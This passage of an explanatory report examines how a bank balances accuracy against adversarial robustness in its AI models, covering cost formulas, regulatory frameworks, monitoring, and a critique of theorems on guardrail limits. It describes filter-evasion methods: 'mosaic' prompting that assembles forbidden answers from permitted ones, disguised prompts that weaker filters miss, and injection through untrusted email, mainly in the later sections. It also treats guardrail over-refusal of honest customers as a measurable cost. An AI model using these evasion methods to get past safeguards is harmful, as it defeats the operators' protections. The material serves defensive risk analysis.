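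Vassilev and colleagues note that robustness may conflict with explainability and fairness as well as with accuracy. Comparing fairness as well could return C to the front if it wrongly rejects far fewer claims from people writing in a second language. The more properties the bank compares, the fewer candidates it can discard, so it should choose the properties before it sees the results. Otherwise, anyone who favours a candidate can add a property on which it does best.

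### Putting a cost on each error

To compare A with B, the bank needs two more numbers. One is q, the share of claims that criminals doctor. The other is k, the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. If an ordinary error costs 1, the average cost per claim is

A: (1 − q) × 0.05 + q × k × 0.90

B: (1 − q) × 0.10 + q × k × 0.45

In each line, the first part is the cost of errors on honest claims and the second is the cost of errors on doctored ones. B is cheaper when its saving on doctored claims is larger than its extra cost on honest ones:

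0.45 × q × k > 0.05 × (1 − q)

This rearranges to

q > 1 / (1 + 9k)

The 9 is the gain in robust accuracy divided by the loss in clean accuracy (45/5). If all errors cost the same, B is the better choice once criminals doctor more than 10% of claims. If an error under attack costs 20 times as much as one on a genuine claim, the threshold falls to 1/181, or about 0.55%.

| Cost of an error under attack, compared with an ordinary error | Share of doctored claims above which B is cheaper |
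|---|---|
| The same | 10% |
| 5 times | 2.2% |
| 20 times | 0.55% |
| 100 times | 0.11% |

To put this in money, suppose an ordinary error costs the bank $30 in staff time and a successful attack costs it $600, so k is 20. For every 100,000 claims, the candidates would cost:

| Share of claims doctored | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $204,000 | $327,000 | $390,000 |
| 0.5% | $419,000 | $434,000 | $508,000 |
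| 1% | $689,000 | $567,000 | $656,000 |
| 2% | $1,227,000 | $834,000 | $953,000 |

C necessarily costs more than B in every row. B becomes cheaper than A once the share of doctored claims passes a threshold somewhere between 0.5% and 1%. The bank is unlikely to know the share that precisely, because it only knows about the doctored claims it has caught. If it caught 300 among last year's 100,000 claims and missed another 300, the true share is 0.6%, not 0.3%, and B is the cheaper model.

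The robust accuracy figures may also mislead, because they come from skilled testers. If real criminals fool A only 50% of the time and B 30% of the time, choosing B gains 20 points instead of 45. The 9 in the formula then becomes 4, and the threshold rises from 0.55% to 1.2%.

A harder problem is that the share of doctored claims depends on which model the bank chooses. At last year's share of 0.3%, A would cost about $312,000 and B about $380,000, so A looks better, but this assumes that criminals won't react to the bank's choice. Criminals who discover that nine in ten doctored claims get past A will send more of them. If the share rises to 1%, A would cost $689,000.

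When the bank can't narrow its estimates, it can compare the most that each choice could cost relative to the other. Suppose the share of doctored claims could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%. Choosing B would then cost at most $123,000 more than choosing A, while choosing A could cost $393,000 more than choosing B. A cautious bank would choose B, even if it thought a low attack rate more likely. But the answer depends on the top of the range. If the bank can rule out anything above 1%, the two maximum extra costs are almost equal, at about $122,000 each.

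The bank can make a similar calculation for its fraud classifier, whose hardened version stops about 600 more frauds per million payments but blocks about 5,000 more honest ones. If each fraud costs $200, the hardened model saves about $119,000, so it is worth using as long as blocking an honest payment costs less than about $24. This limit applies if criminals disguise every fraud. If they disguise only half, the hardened model stops half as many extra frauds, and the limit drops to about $12.

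The choice also depends on whose costs the bank counts. Suppose a blocked payment costs the bank $10 in calls and lost fees, and the customer would have paid another $20 to avoid the trouble. The bank would use the hardened model if it counted only its own $10, but not if it counted the full $30.

### Four ways to decide

Expected cost is one of several rules an organisation could use. The last column of this table shows the result of applying each rule to the three candidates for disputed charges.

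| Rule | Suits | Main weakness | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a minimum for one property, then take the best candidate on the other | Cases where a law, a contract or a shortage of staff fixes a limit | A tiny shortfall rules out a candidate that is much better otherwise | A if clean accuracy must reach 92%; B if robust accuracy must reach 50% |
| Choose the lowest expected cost | Frequent, reversible errors with known costs | Depends on guesses about attackers | A below about 0.55% doctored claims; B above it |
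| Sort uses into risk tiers, each with its own controls | Organisations with many systems | Two quite different systems can land in the same tier | Depends on the requirements of the tier |
| Do not deploy | Severe or irreversible harm, or no candidate within the limits | People go without the benefits | Employees decide every claim |

A minimum is the easiest rule to audit, and the bank can apply it without estimating the attack rate. The best minimums come from a real constraint. For example, if the bank has only enough staff to correct 6,000 wrongly decided claims in 100,000, it needs a clean accuracy of at least 94%, which leaves only A. Without such a constraint, the result may just reflect which property the bank chose to put the minimum on. A strict minimum of 90% for clean accuracy would also reject a candidate with 89.9% clean accuracy and 80% robust accuracy in favour of B, which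 few people would defend. Whoever applies the rule should therefore review the candidates that narrowly failed it.

The first two rules can disagree about compromise candidates. Suppose a fourth model has 92% clean accuracy and 25% robust accuracy. Neither A nor B beats it on both, and it would win under a minimum of 92% for clean accuracy. Yet it could never have the lowest expected cost, whatever the attack rate or the harm. If the bank sent 40% of claims at random to A and 60% to B, it would get the same 92% clean accuracy with 37% robust accuracy. (The mixture is only a yardstick. In practice, a criminal could resubmit a claim until it reached A.)

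Expected cost works less well for rare disasters. Averaging can make a small chance of emptying thousands of accounts look like a modest yearly expense, even though the bank might not survive such a loss. For these harms, it is safer to require a minimum level of robustness or refuse to deploy the system.

To decide whether to deploy either model, the bank has to compare both with having employees decide claims, as they do now. If an employee takes ten minutes per claim and costs $36 an hour, deciding 100,000 claims costs $600,000, plus the cost of the employees' mistakes. Both models cost less than that when criminals doctor 0.5% of claims. At 2%, both cost more, so a bank that compared only A with B would choose B and overlook the cheaper option of leaving the decisions to employees. Vassilev and colleagues add that organisations that delegate high-stakes decisions to models may need measures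 beyond adversarial testing.

### Risk tiers and the OCC's framework

A large bank may have hundreds of AI systems and can't make a careful estimate for each one. Sorting them into tiers lets it put most of its effort into the systems that could do the most harm. The supervisory framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 shows how this could work.

The OCC writes that as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, a bank's use of it may warrant less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Classification may depend on those consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

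Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors for classifying a use, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how wide the system's permissions are. For the bank in this example, the factors might lead to tiers like these, which are invented and not the OCC's own:

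| Use | Harm if an attack succeeds | Requirement before release |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafts letters that staff edit and send | Usually small, since an employee reads each letter | A standard set of attacks; no minimum for robustness |
| The assistant issues refunds of up to $50 | Small sums, partly recoverable | Attack success below 5% within the attacker's stated budget; a limit in the payment software |
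| An agent changes the phone number on an account | A criminal may take over the account | An independent red team; the customer confirms each change through another channel |

The model that drafts letters may be the most advanced of the three, but it has the lightest requirements. The tiers also affect how the bank balances robustness against accuracy. In the lowest tier, the bank can choose the candidate that writes the best letters. In the middle tier, someone still has to choose the limit, here 5%, and the bank has to reject any candidate above it, even one that handles ordinary requests much better.

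The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. This may make the bank's job easier, because it probably already has a dollar limit on fraud losses and can count theft through doctored claims towards that limit. It doesn't need to set a separate tolerance for adversarial robustness, which few directors would know how to judge.

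The framework imposes no duties on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. But Morrison Foerster sees it as a guide to what examiners may consider, so a bank has good reason to read it before an examination.

It is also aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, such as the customer assistant. For other models, including the fraud classifier and the three candidates for disputed charges, the OCC refers examiners to *Model Risk Management*, separate guidance that it issued with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in April 2026. Under that guidance, a bank should match the rigour of its validation to the model's complexity and importance, and should generally validate a model before first using it, according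 to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*. The regulators allow exceptions for urgent business needs if the bank has other controls to compensate. A sudden wave of fraud might qualify, since the bank could want to start using a hardened model within days and could compensate by confirming suspicious payments by phone.

Many American banks will face a different set of risk tiers. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group of state bank supervisors published these tiers for examiners in September 2026, along with questions and documents. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

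### Changing the system to make the choice easier

The bank may not have to accept either A or B as it stands. Suppose employees decide all claims over $500, which make up one claim in ten. The bank takes the amount from its own payment records, so a criminal can't make a large claim look small. Criminals who want to avoid the employees have to claim $500 or less, and the average amount they steal at a time falls from $600 to $200.

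An error under attack then costs about 7 times as much as an ordinary one, instead of 20 times. By the same formula as before, B becomes the better choice only when criminals doctor more than about 1.6% of claims. The bank can therefore keep A, which treats honest customers better, unless attacks become about three times as common as the 0.5% it expects. At the expected rate, A with employee review costs about $299,000 per 100,000 claims, including $60,000 for the employees' time, compared with $419,000 for A alone.

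This arrangement works because a criminal can't take a large sum in one claim without triggering the check. But a criminal may still file many claims of $450, so the bank would need to add up the claims on each account.

Morrison Foerster describes two levels of human involvement. A human "in the loop" approves an action before the system carries it out. A human "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and the practical ability to step in. The second is much cheaper, but it offers little protection if the refund leaves the bank within a second. Holding each refund for a day would give the person watching time to act, but honest customers would wait a day for their money.

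For the customer assistant, narrower permissions can partly replace a stronger defence, as in CaMeL. Vassilev and colleagues suggest a simpler option, which is to let a model handle untrusted material only through a well-defined interface. One model might read the customer's email and fill in a form with the date, the amount and a shop from a fixed list. The model that issues refunds would see only that form. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a field that accepts only a date. Customers with unusual problems would be worse off, because the form would have no field for explaining them.

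The bank can also keep its strictest protection for the riskiest actions. If a sensitive filter runs only when the assistant is about to issue a refund or change an account, it won't wrongly block a customer who asks how a scam works. The bank could also tolerate more false alarms from this filter, because it can send a flagged refund to an employee.

The bank should plot all of these options alongside the original candidates and add axes for financial cost and waiting time. A plot of accuracy and robustness alone would make these options look better than they are. Employee review, for example, improves both, so it would seem to have no drawbacks.

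### What the decision record should contain

An auditor or examiner who arrives a year later can't judge the decision from the test results alone. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document, before deployment and after any material change, what a system is and isn't designed to do, which data it may use, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. That describes the system. To defend the balance it chose, the bank also has to explain why it turned down the alternatives. Here is an invented record for the disputed charges:

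| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use A for claims up to $500; employees decide larger claims |
| Risk tolerance | At most $350,000 in errors, theft and review costs per 100,000 claims; set on 2 March, before testing |
| Tests | Version number and threat model; 2,000 doctored and 10,000 ordinary claims; results from 20 April |
| Estimates | Criminals doctor 0.5% of claims, possibly up to 2%; an ordinary error costs $30; a theft below the limit costs $200 |
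| Rejected options | A alone, $419,000; B alone, $434,000; B with employee review, $404,000; C, worse than B on both measures; employees for every claim, at least $600,000 |
| Who bears the cost | The bank pays for thefts; about 5% of honest customers with smaller claims get a wrong decision and have to appeal; those with larger claims wait for an employee |
| Remaining risk | Above about 0.8% doctored claims, the cost exceeds the tolerance |
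| Approval | The executive responsible for both fraud losses and customer complaints, with comments from the security and customer service teams |
| Reopen the decision if | Criminals doctor more than 0.8% of claims, a new attack appears, or the model, the refund limit or the appeals process changes |

The dates show that the bank set its tolerance before it saw the results. The list of estimates lets a reader rework the calculation with other numbers, which is more useful than a statement that the bank "considered the risks". If the record left out the rejected options, the bank could make a poor choice look good by comparing it with a worse one.

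The $299,000 total adds thefts from the bank to the cost of handling wrong decisions about honest customers, but it leaves out the customers' own time and worry. It also doesn't show whether most of the wrong decisions fall on one group. The record should include the number of people affected in each group and how they can appeal.

Whoever signs the record should answer for both thefts and wrongly rejected claims, because a head of security has little reason to worry about rejected claims and a head of customer service has little reason to worry about thefts. Morrison Foerster mentions accountable executives, an owner for each use and formal approval at important stages of a system's life. The bank could have the owner of the disputes process write the record and a more senior executive approve it.

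AI companies have published parts of such a record. Anthropic explained its decision to set a wide margin on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, identified one group that the margin disadvantages and said that the arrangement is temporary. Its less restricted version for vetted specialists amounts to a separate tier. Moonshot published the hacking score of a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it rejected, which was trained on the uncut data. Both companies were explaining products they wanted to sell, so a buyer should treat the explanations as a starting point for questions.

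Anthropic also reopened a decision when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filters. The bank should decide in advance what would make it reopen its own decision, and what it would do next. For example, if criminals start to doctor 1% of claims, switching to B would be worse than keeping A, because with employee review in place B performs better only above about 1.6%. Lowering the $500 limit might help, if the bank has enough employees to review the extra claims.

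## Monitoring and updating after release

The bank chose its balance between accuracy and robustness by testing particular versions of its models against the attacks and customer requests it knew about. All of these change after release. Criminals who learn that employees check every claim over $500 start filing claims for $450. Customers ask the assistant about a scam that didn't exist when the bank tested it. The supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, and the new one refuses different questions. In its catalogue of attacks, NIST (2025) warns that an evaluation measures vulnerabilities only "at a particular moment in time", and that a new attack or a more capable model may change the result.

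The bank also has to find out which of these has changed. Suppose criminals obtain 40 fraudulent refunds from the assistant in a month, up from 20. They may be trying twice as often, in which case the assistant is no weaker and a lower refund limit may be enough. Or they may be trying no more often but succeeding twice as often, which suggests a new attack that the guardrails don't stop. The bank can tell these apart only if it counts failed attempts as well as successful ones.

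### What the frameworks and standards require after release

Several parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework cover monitoring. MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring how the system and its components function and behave in production. MEASURE 3 covers tracking risks over time, including unanticipated ones, and giving users a way to report problems and appeal against outcomes. MANAGE 4.1 calls for carrying out a monitoring plan that includes user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery and change management. GOVERN 1.5 covers deciding who reviews the risk management process and how often.

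NIST's online Playbook addresses the bank's problem more directly. Its *Manage* page states that trade-offs between trustworthiness characteristics may need regular reassessment throughout a system's life. It also suggests documenting how the people responsible will deal with a change in accuracy, whether an adversary or an unrelated change in the business caused it. A bank that documented this properly would have most of a monitoring plan.

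ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide what to monitor, how and when, but requires it to follow its plan. If the bank planned quarterly reviews of its fraud classifier and skipped two, an auditor can record a nonconformity. The organisation must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Annex A adds controls for monitoring performance, for repairs and updates, and for keeping event logs at least while the system is in use.

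ETSI's EN 304 223 requires system operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. It also calls for analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour, including gradual changes. A major update should be treated as a new version and undergo new security testing. Developers should help operators prepare for model changes, for example by giving them early access to the new version. The bank could require this help in its contract with the assistant's supplier.

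Article 72 of the AI Act is the only binding provision of the four. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The monitoring must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Article 72 covers the bank's loan model but not its fraud classifier. The bank may build the monitoring into what it already does under financial services law.

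| Document | Monitoring after release | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Functions, behaviour, emerging risks, user feedback and appeals | Measures, frequency and alarm levels |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the organisation has planned, with event logs and repeated risk assessments | Nearly everything, but it has to follow its own plan |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Logs, anomalies and changes in behaviour that could affect security | Alarm levels, and any check on false refusals |
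| AI Act, Article 72 | Data showing continued compliance with all the requirements for high-risk systems | The plan's measures and alarm levels, subject to the authorities |

A provider that monitors only attacks does not comply with Article 72, because the article refers to all the requirements together. ETSI's provisions concern security, so a bank could follow them and never notice that each security update makes its assistant refuse more customers.

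### NIST's 2026 work on monitoring and incidents

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines why organisations find monitoring difficult. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included about 200 experts from outside government. It sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Successful attacks belong under security. False refusals have no category of their own and would probably come under functionality or human factors, so two teams could again end up monitoring different sides of the same trade-off.

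Participants complained that nobody had settled what to measure, how far a measurement may move from its baseline before someone acts, or what to do when an alarm goes off. Rao and colleagues record these gaps without proposing values. They also describe logs scattered across separate systems. In the bank's case, the supplier may hold the assistant's answers, the bank the customer's emails, and a payment company the record of the refund, and an investigator needs all three to reconstruct one theft.

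Incident response is a separate line of work. NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings as IR 8621 that autumn. According to NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The planned work includes an update of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, including who has to switch off the bank's assistant if it is hijacked.

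NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe planned recommendations on misuse and malfunction that focus particularly on harm to national security and public safety. A faulty update that makes a system refuse thousands of honest customers is also a malfunction, but it may get little attention. NIST and two other US agencies have already issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI agents that act outside their instructions, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

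### Vassilev's theorem, step by step

NIST also presents a mathematical argument for continuous monitoring. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to guardrails. In its announcement, NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. If that is right, the bank can never finish securing its assistant, even if it refuses more customers.

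The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, which *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then stops. A million repetitions of the letter A have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random letters almost certainly have high complexity because the program has to contain roughly the whole string.

Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. According to his Theorem 2, for any such checker there is a true statement that it will never accept, whatever proof it receives.

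1. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy considers unacceptable and blocks. Vassilev argues that Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless request in front of it.

2. Choose a number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

3. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. (There are just 14 programs of one to three bits, for example.) Since Γ is infinite, T must be true for infinitely many prompts in it.

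4. Now write a search program. It goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.

5. The search program has a fixed part, plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. If the fixed part takes a million bits and n is two million, the whole program has about 1,000,021 bits, far fewer than n.

6. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n would have output x. But T states that no such program exists, and the checker accepts only true statements. The search therefore never succeeds, so the checker can't prove T for any prompt, although T is true for infinitely many.

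This is essentially the version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, with prompts in place of arbitrary strings. The reasoning is sound if the search program can list the prompts in Γ. The problem is in the paper's next sentence, where Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy" and jailbreak the system.

### Whether a harmful prompt has to get through

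The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The checker fails to prove a statement about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without that statement. The proof also takes its prompts from Γ, which by definition contains only prompts the policy already blocks.

The theorem can apply to a filter that lets no harmful prompt through. If a filter blocks every prompt, its Γ contains all possible prompts, so the theorem applies and there are true statements about program length that its checker can't prove. That filter is useless, but the same is true of a service that blocks everything except a menu of 100 questions, like those banks ran long before language models. Staff can read all 100 questions and remove any that could cause harm. The blocked set is still infinite and the theorem still holds, but there is no harmful prompt for an attacker to find.

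A defender of the argument could say that a useful filter has to accept ordinary language and lets through whatever it can't prove harmful. Any harmful prompt that nobody could prove harmful would then get through. Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt" as a kind of statement that the checker might have to prove, but he proves his theorem for a different statement, that all programs that output x are long. His search method won't work for claims of harm, because finding a short program that outputs x contradicts the statement about program length but not the claim that x is harmful.

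Step 1 has a related problem, because Vassilev assumes without argument that the policy also blocks the lengthened prompt. A real filter might let it through, which would be a jailbreak. The definition of Γ rules out this possibility by treating "harmful" and "blocked" as the same thing.

Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. This version is weaker still. A maximum length makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a checker could in principle contain a table of every true statement of the form T about them. The search program would have to include that table, so it would no longer be shorter than n, and the contradiction in step 6 would disappear. Nobody could build such a table, but that is a practical limit on resources, which Vassilev already recognises in observing that no organisation can test every possible prompt.

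Published responses have mostly accepted the claim. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeats it in the title, and the security writer disesdi concludes that "AI is unsecurable through guardrails". Hasan (2026) builds on it in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The paper considers records that contain an input, the AI system's output and the policy. It shows that for any fixed proof system there is some n beyond which the system cannot prove, for any such record, that "this record complies with the policy and its complexity is greater than n".

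From this, Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records of high complexity. But the hard part of the combined statement to prove is that the record is complex. If the policy is "refund no more than $50" and the assistant refunds $30 after a long, rambling email, anyone can verify that 30 is less than 50 without proving that the email is complex. Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which makes sense only if compliant outputs have such proofs.

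None of this shows that the bank's guardrails are safe. Testers have broken every leading model they seriously attacked, and those results are better evidence than the theorem for expecting weaknesses in an assistant that accepts ordinary language.

### Other limits on what filters can do

Earlier theoretical results in *LLM Censorship* (2023), which NIST's catalogue cites, apply more directly to harmful prompts. They concern filters that judge an output by its meaning. For example, a prompt might contain a computer program and ask the model to run it and report the result. The request is harmful only if the program eventually prints something forbidden. No algorithm can predict this for every program, for the same reason that none can always tell whether a program will stop.

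A filter can still block every program it can't decide about, but it will then refuse some harmless ones. The result rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. In that sense, it proves a trade-off between robustness and false refusals for an extreme case. *What AI Cannot Solve* cautions that such limits apply to guarantees over all inputs, and that individual cases can still be solvable.

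The same work on censorship describes "mosaic" prompting, in which an attacker obtains several permitted answers and combines them into a forbidden one. Someone might ask the bank's assistant, in separate conversations, how it verifies addresses, when it asks for a second check and how long a refund takes. Each answer is harmless on its own, so a filter that sees one conversation at a time can't stop this, but a log that groups requests by account might reveal it.

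*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can disguise a harmful prompt so that the model can still work out what it means but a filter with less computing power can't tell it from a harmless one. Output filters face similar barriers. These results count against the common practice of putting a small filter in front of a large model. Their implications for a check inside the model, such as Anthropic's probe, are less clear because they concern filters that don't use the model's internals.

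*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within its framework, that if a model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. NIST's catalogue cites this result. Longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore doesn't make the model safe. The bank can limit prompt length, but this would also cut off customers with complicated complaints.

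| Work | What it rules out | What the bank can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev | Proving every true statement about the complexity of blocked prompts | Block prompts without such proofs |
| *LLM Censorship* | Judging every output correctly by its meaning | Block undecided cases and accept more false refusals |
| *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* | Reliable filtering by something weaker than the model | Limit what the model can do if the filter fails |
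| Wolf | Safety through making a bad behaviour merely rare | Limit prompt length; enforce the refund limit elsewhere |

The fraud classifier has a similar limit. NIST cites a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is hard. The bank therefore can't expect an attack detector to catch disguised payments that its best classifier misses, and it will learn of many of them only when cardholders complain.

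### Making attacks cost more than they earn

Vassilev's remedy, which doesn't depend on his theorem, has three parts, as NIST describes it: red teams that constantly search for new adversarial prompts, updates that harden the guardrails against what they find, and operations designed to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find such prompts, and that a prompt that worked against the old policy may fail against an updated one.

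Suppose it costs a criminal $5,000 to find a prompt that gets the assistant to issue false refunds, and each refund is limited to $50. The criminal needs more than 100 refunds to make a profit. If the bank notices after 40 and blocks the prompt, the criminal has taken $2,000, for a net loss of $3,000. If the bank notices only after 300, the criminal makes a profit of $10,000. Quicker detection can therefore protect the bank as much as a stronger guardrail, without making the assistant refuse any customers.

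An attack that loses money against one bank can make money if the same prompt works at others. Vassilev warns that once someone exploits a weakness in one company's system, attackers soon exploit it in other systems that share it. Five banks with the same assistant would each lose 40 refunds before noticing, 200 in all, and the criminal would make $5,000. If the first bank warned the other four in time, the attack would lose money again. Banks therefore have a practical reason to take part in the information sharing that NIST wants to develop, even if they would prefer not to disclose thefts.

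Some attackers want to embarrass the bank or disrupt its service rather than make money, so no refund limit will deter them. The bank has to rely more on limiting the damage from their attacks and recovering quickly.

### Logs and alarms

To investigate a theft, the bank needs a record of each request that includes the version of the whole system, the outside material the assistant read, every action it attempted, and any filter that intervened. Attempts that the payment software rejected are particularly useful because they reveal attacks before any money is lost. The bank has to start recording before the first incident, because it can't recover an email or web page that has since changed.

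The bank needs one alarm for attacks and another for false refusals. Suppose its assistant receives 20,000 requests a day and normally refuses 0.5% of them, or about 100. If refusals vary only by chance, the daily number will rarely exceed 130, so the bank could set its alarm there. An update that raises the rate to 0.6% would bring the average to 120 and set off this alarm about one day in five. Over a week, the bank would see about 840 refusals instead of 700, which would almost never happen by chance. The bank can therefore use a daily alarm to catch sudden failures and a weekly total to catch slow ones. Real requests come in clusters, which makes refusals vary more, so the bank should set both alarm levels from its own records.

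A rise in refusals can also mean that the filter is stopping a wave of attacks. To find out whether this is the cause, employees have to read a random sample of refused requests. They should also read some answered requests, because an attack that gets past every filter triggers no alarm. Customers' complaints help, but Rao and colleagues report that feedback surveys tend to attract unhappy users and that many other users ignore them.

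Cardholders usually complain within weeks about frauds the classifier missed, but nobody later reports whether a blocked payment was honest. To find out, the bank can phone the customer, or let through a small random sample of low-value payments that the classifier wanted to block. In the invented figures for the hardened model, about 12% of blocked payments are frauds when nobody disguises the frauds. At that rate, letting through 500 flagged payments of $20 each would cost about $1,200 in fraud and give the bank a direct estimate of how many honest customers it is turning away.

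### Testing each update for both kinds of error

After finding a new attack, developers often add a rule or retrain a filter to block it. Each change may block only a few legitimate requests, but these losses can add up. Suppose the bank makes 20 updates in a year, and each newly blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests. If the updates block different requests, together they block 1%. All 20 would pass a check that rejects only updates that newly block more than 0.1%.

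The bank should therefore compare each new version with the original release as well as with the previous version. This also makes the loss easier to detect. In the table, a test misses the loss if it includes none of the newly blocked legitimate requests.

| Legitimate requests in the test | Chance of missing one update's 0.05% | Chance of missing the total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 13% |
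| 1,000 | 61% | less than 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 22% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | practically zero |

With a test of 1,000 requests, the bank would usually miss the effect of a single update, but comparing the current version with the original release would show about ten newly blocked requests. The bank should also add recent requests to the test, because last year's won't cover scams that have appeared since.

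One fixed allowance for all updates is better than a separate limit for each. If the bank decides at release that updates may together block at most another 0.3% of legitimate requests, six updates of 0.05% use up the allowance. Before the seventh, the developers have to remove or narrow an old rule, or go back to whoever approved the original trade-off. They can often remove a rule, because one written for an old model may be unnecessary for its replacement. They can check by running the old attacks with the rule switched off.

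The regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything, has to cover both sides. For the assistant, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Run the new attack and all the stored ones against the new version.

2. Run the stored legitimate requests, and compare refusals and completed tasks with the previous version and with the original release.

3. Give the new version a small share of live traffic, with the old version handling the rest.

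4. Extend it to everyone if both alarms stay quiet, and keep the old version ready.

Testers should still attack the fix itself before the bank extends it to everyone.

An attack in progress may not leave time for all this. The bank can first lower the refund limit or send every refund to an employee, both within minutes and without changing the model. If it has to release an untested filter, it can set an expiry date so that a filter that refuses too many customers doesn't stay in place because everyone forgot about it.

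Rolling back an update needs similar care. Suppose a new filter stops an attack but also refuses one customer in ten, so the bank restores the previous version. That version is still vulnerable to the attack, so the bank should tighten the refund limit at the same time. Rollback may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the underlying model. A contract can require notice of changes and a period in which both versions are available.

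### The costs of monitoring

Logs detailed enough to investigate an attack contain customers' names, account details and complaints. Rao and colleagues note that summaries protect users' privacy better but leave out details an investigator needs. The bank can keep full conversations for a few weeks, restrict who may read them, and keep only counts after that. An attack that nobody notices for three months will then be harder to reconstruct. The stored conversations are also worth stealing, so the bank has to protect them like any other customer data.

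Running checks after the assistant answers, instead of before, saves every customer a wait but can only limit the damage. Testing a fix delays its release, and criminals can keep using the exploit while the bank makes sure that the fix won't cause the assistant to refuse honest customers. A day's delay may be acceptable for a $50 refund if the bank has lowered the refund limit in the meantime.

Staff may be the largest expense. Reading 300 requests a day at two minutes each takes ten hours, which costs about $131,000 a year at $36 an hour. Participants in NIST's workshops doubted that human reviewers could keep up as systems grow, and asked how far a language model could judge the outputs instead. People would still have to check a sample of the model's decisions. These costs belong in the comparison the bank used to choose its defences. A guardrail that needs constant updates and review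 may cost more over a year than a simpler one that refuses slightly more customers, or than having employees approve the refunds.
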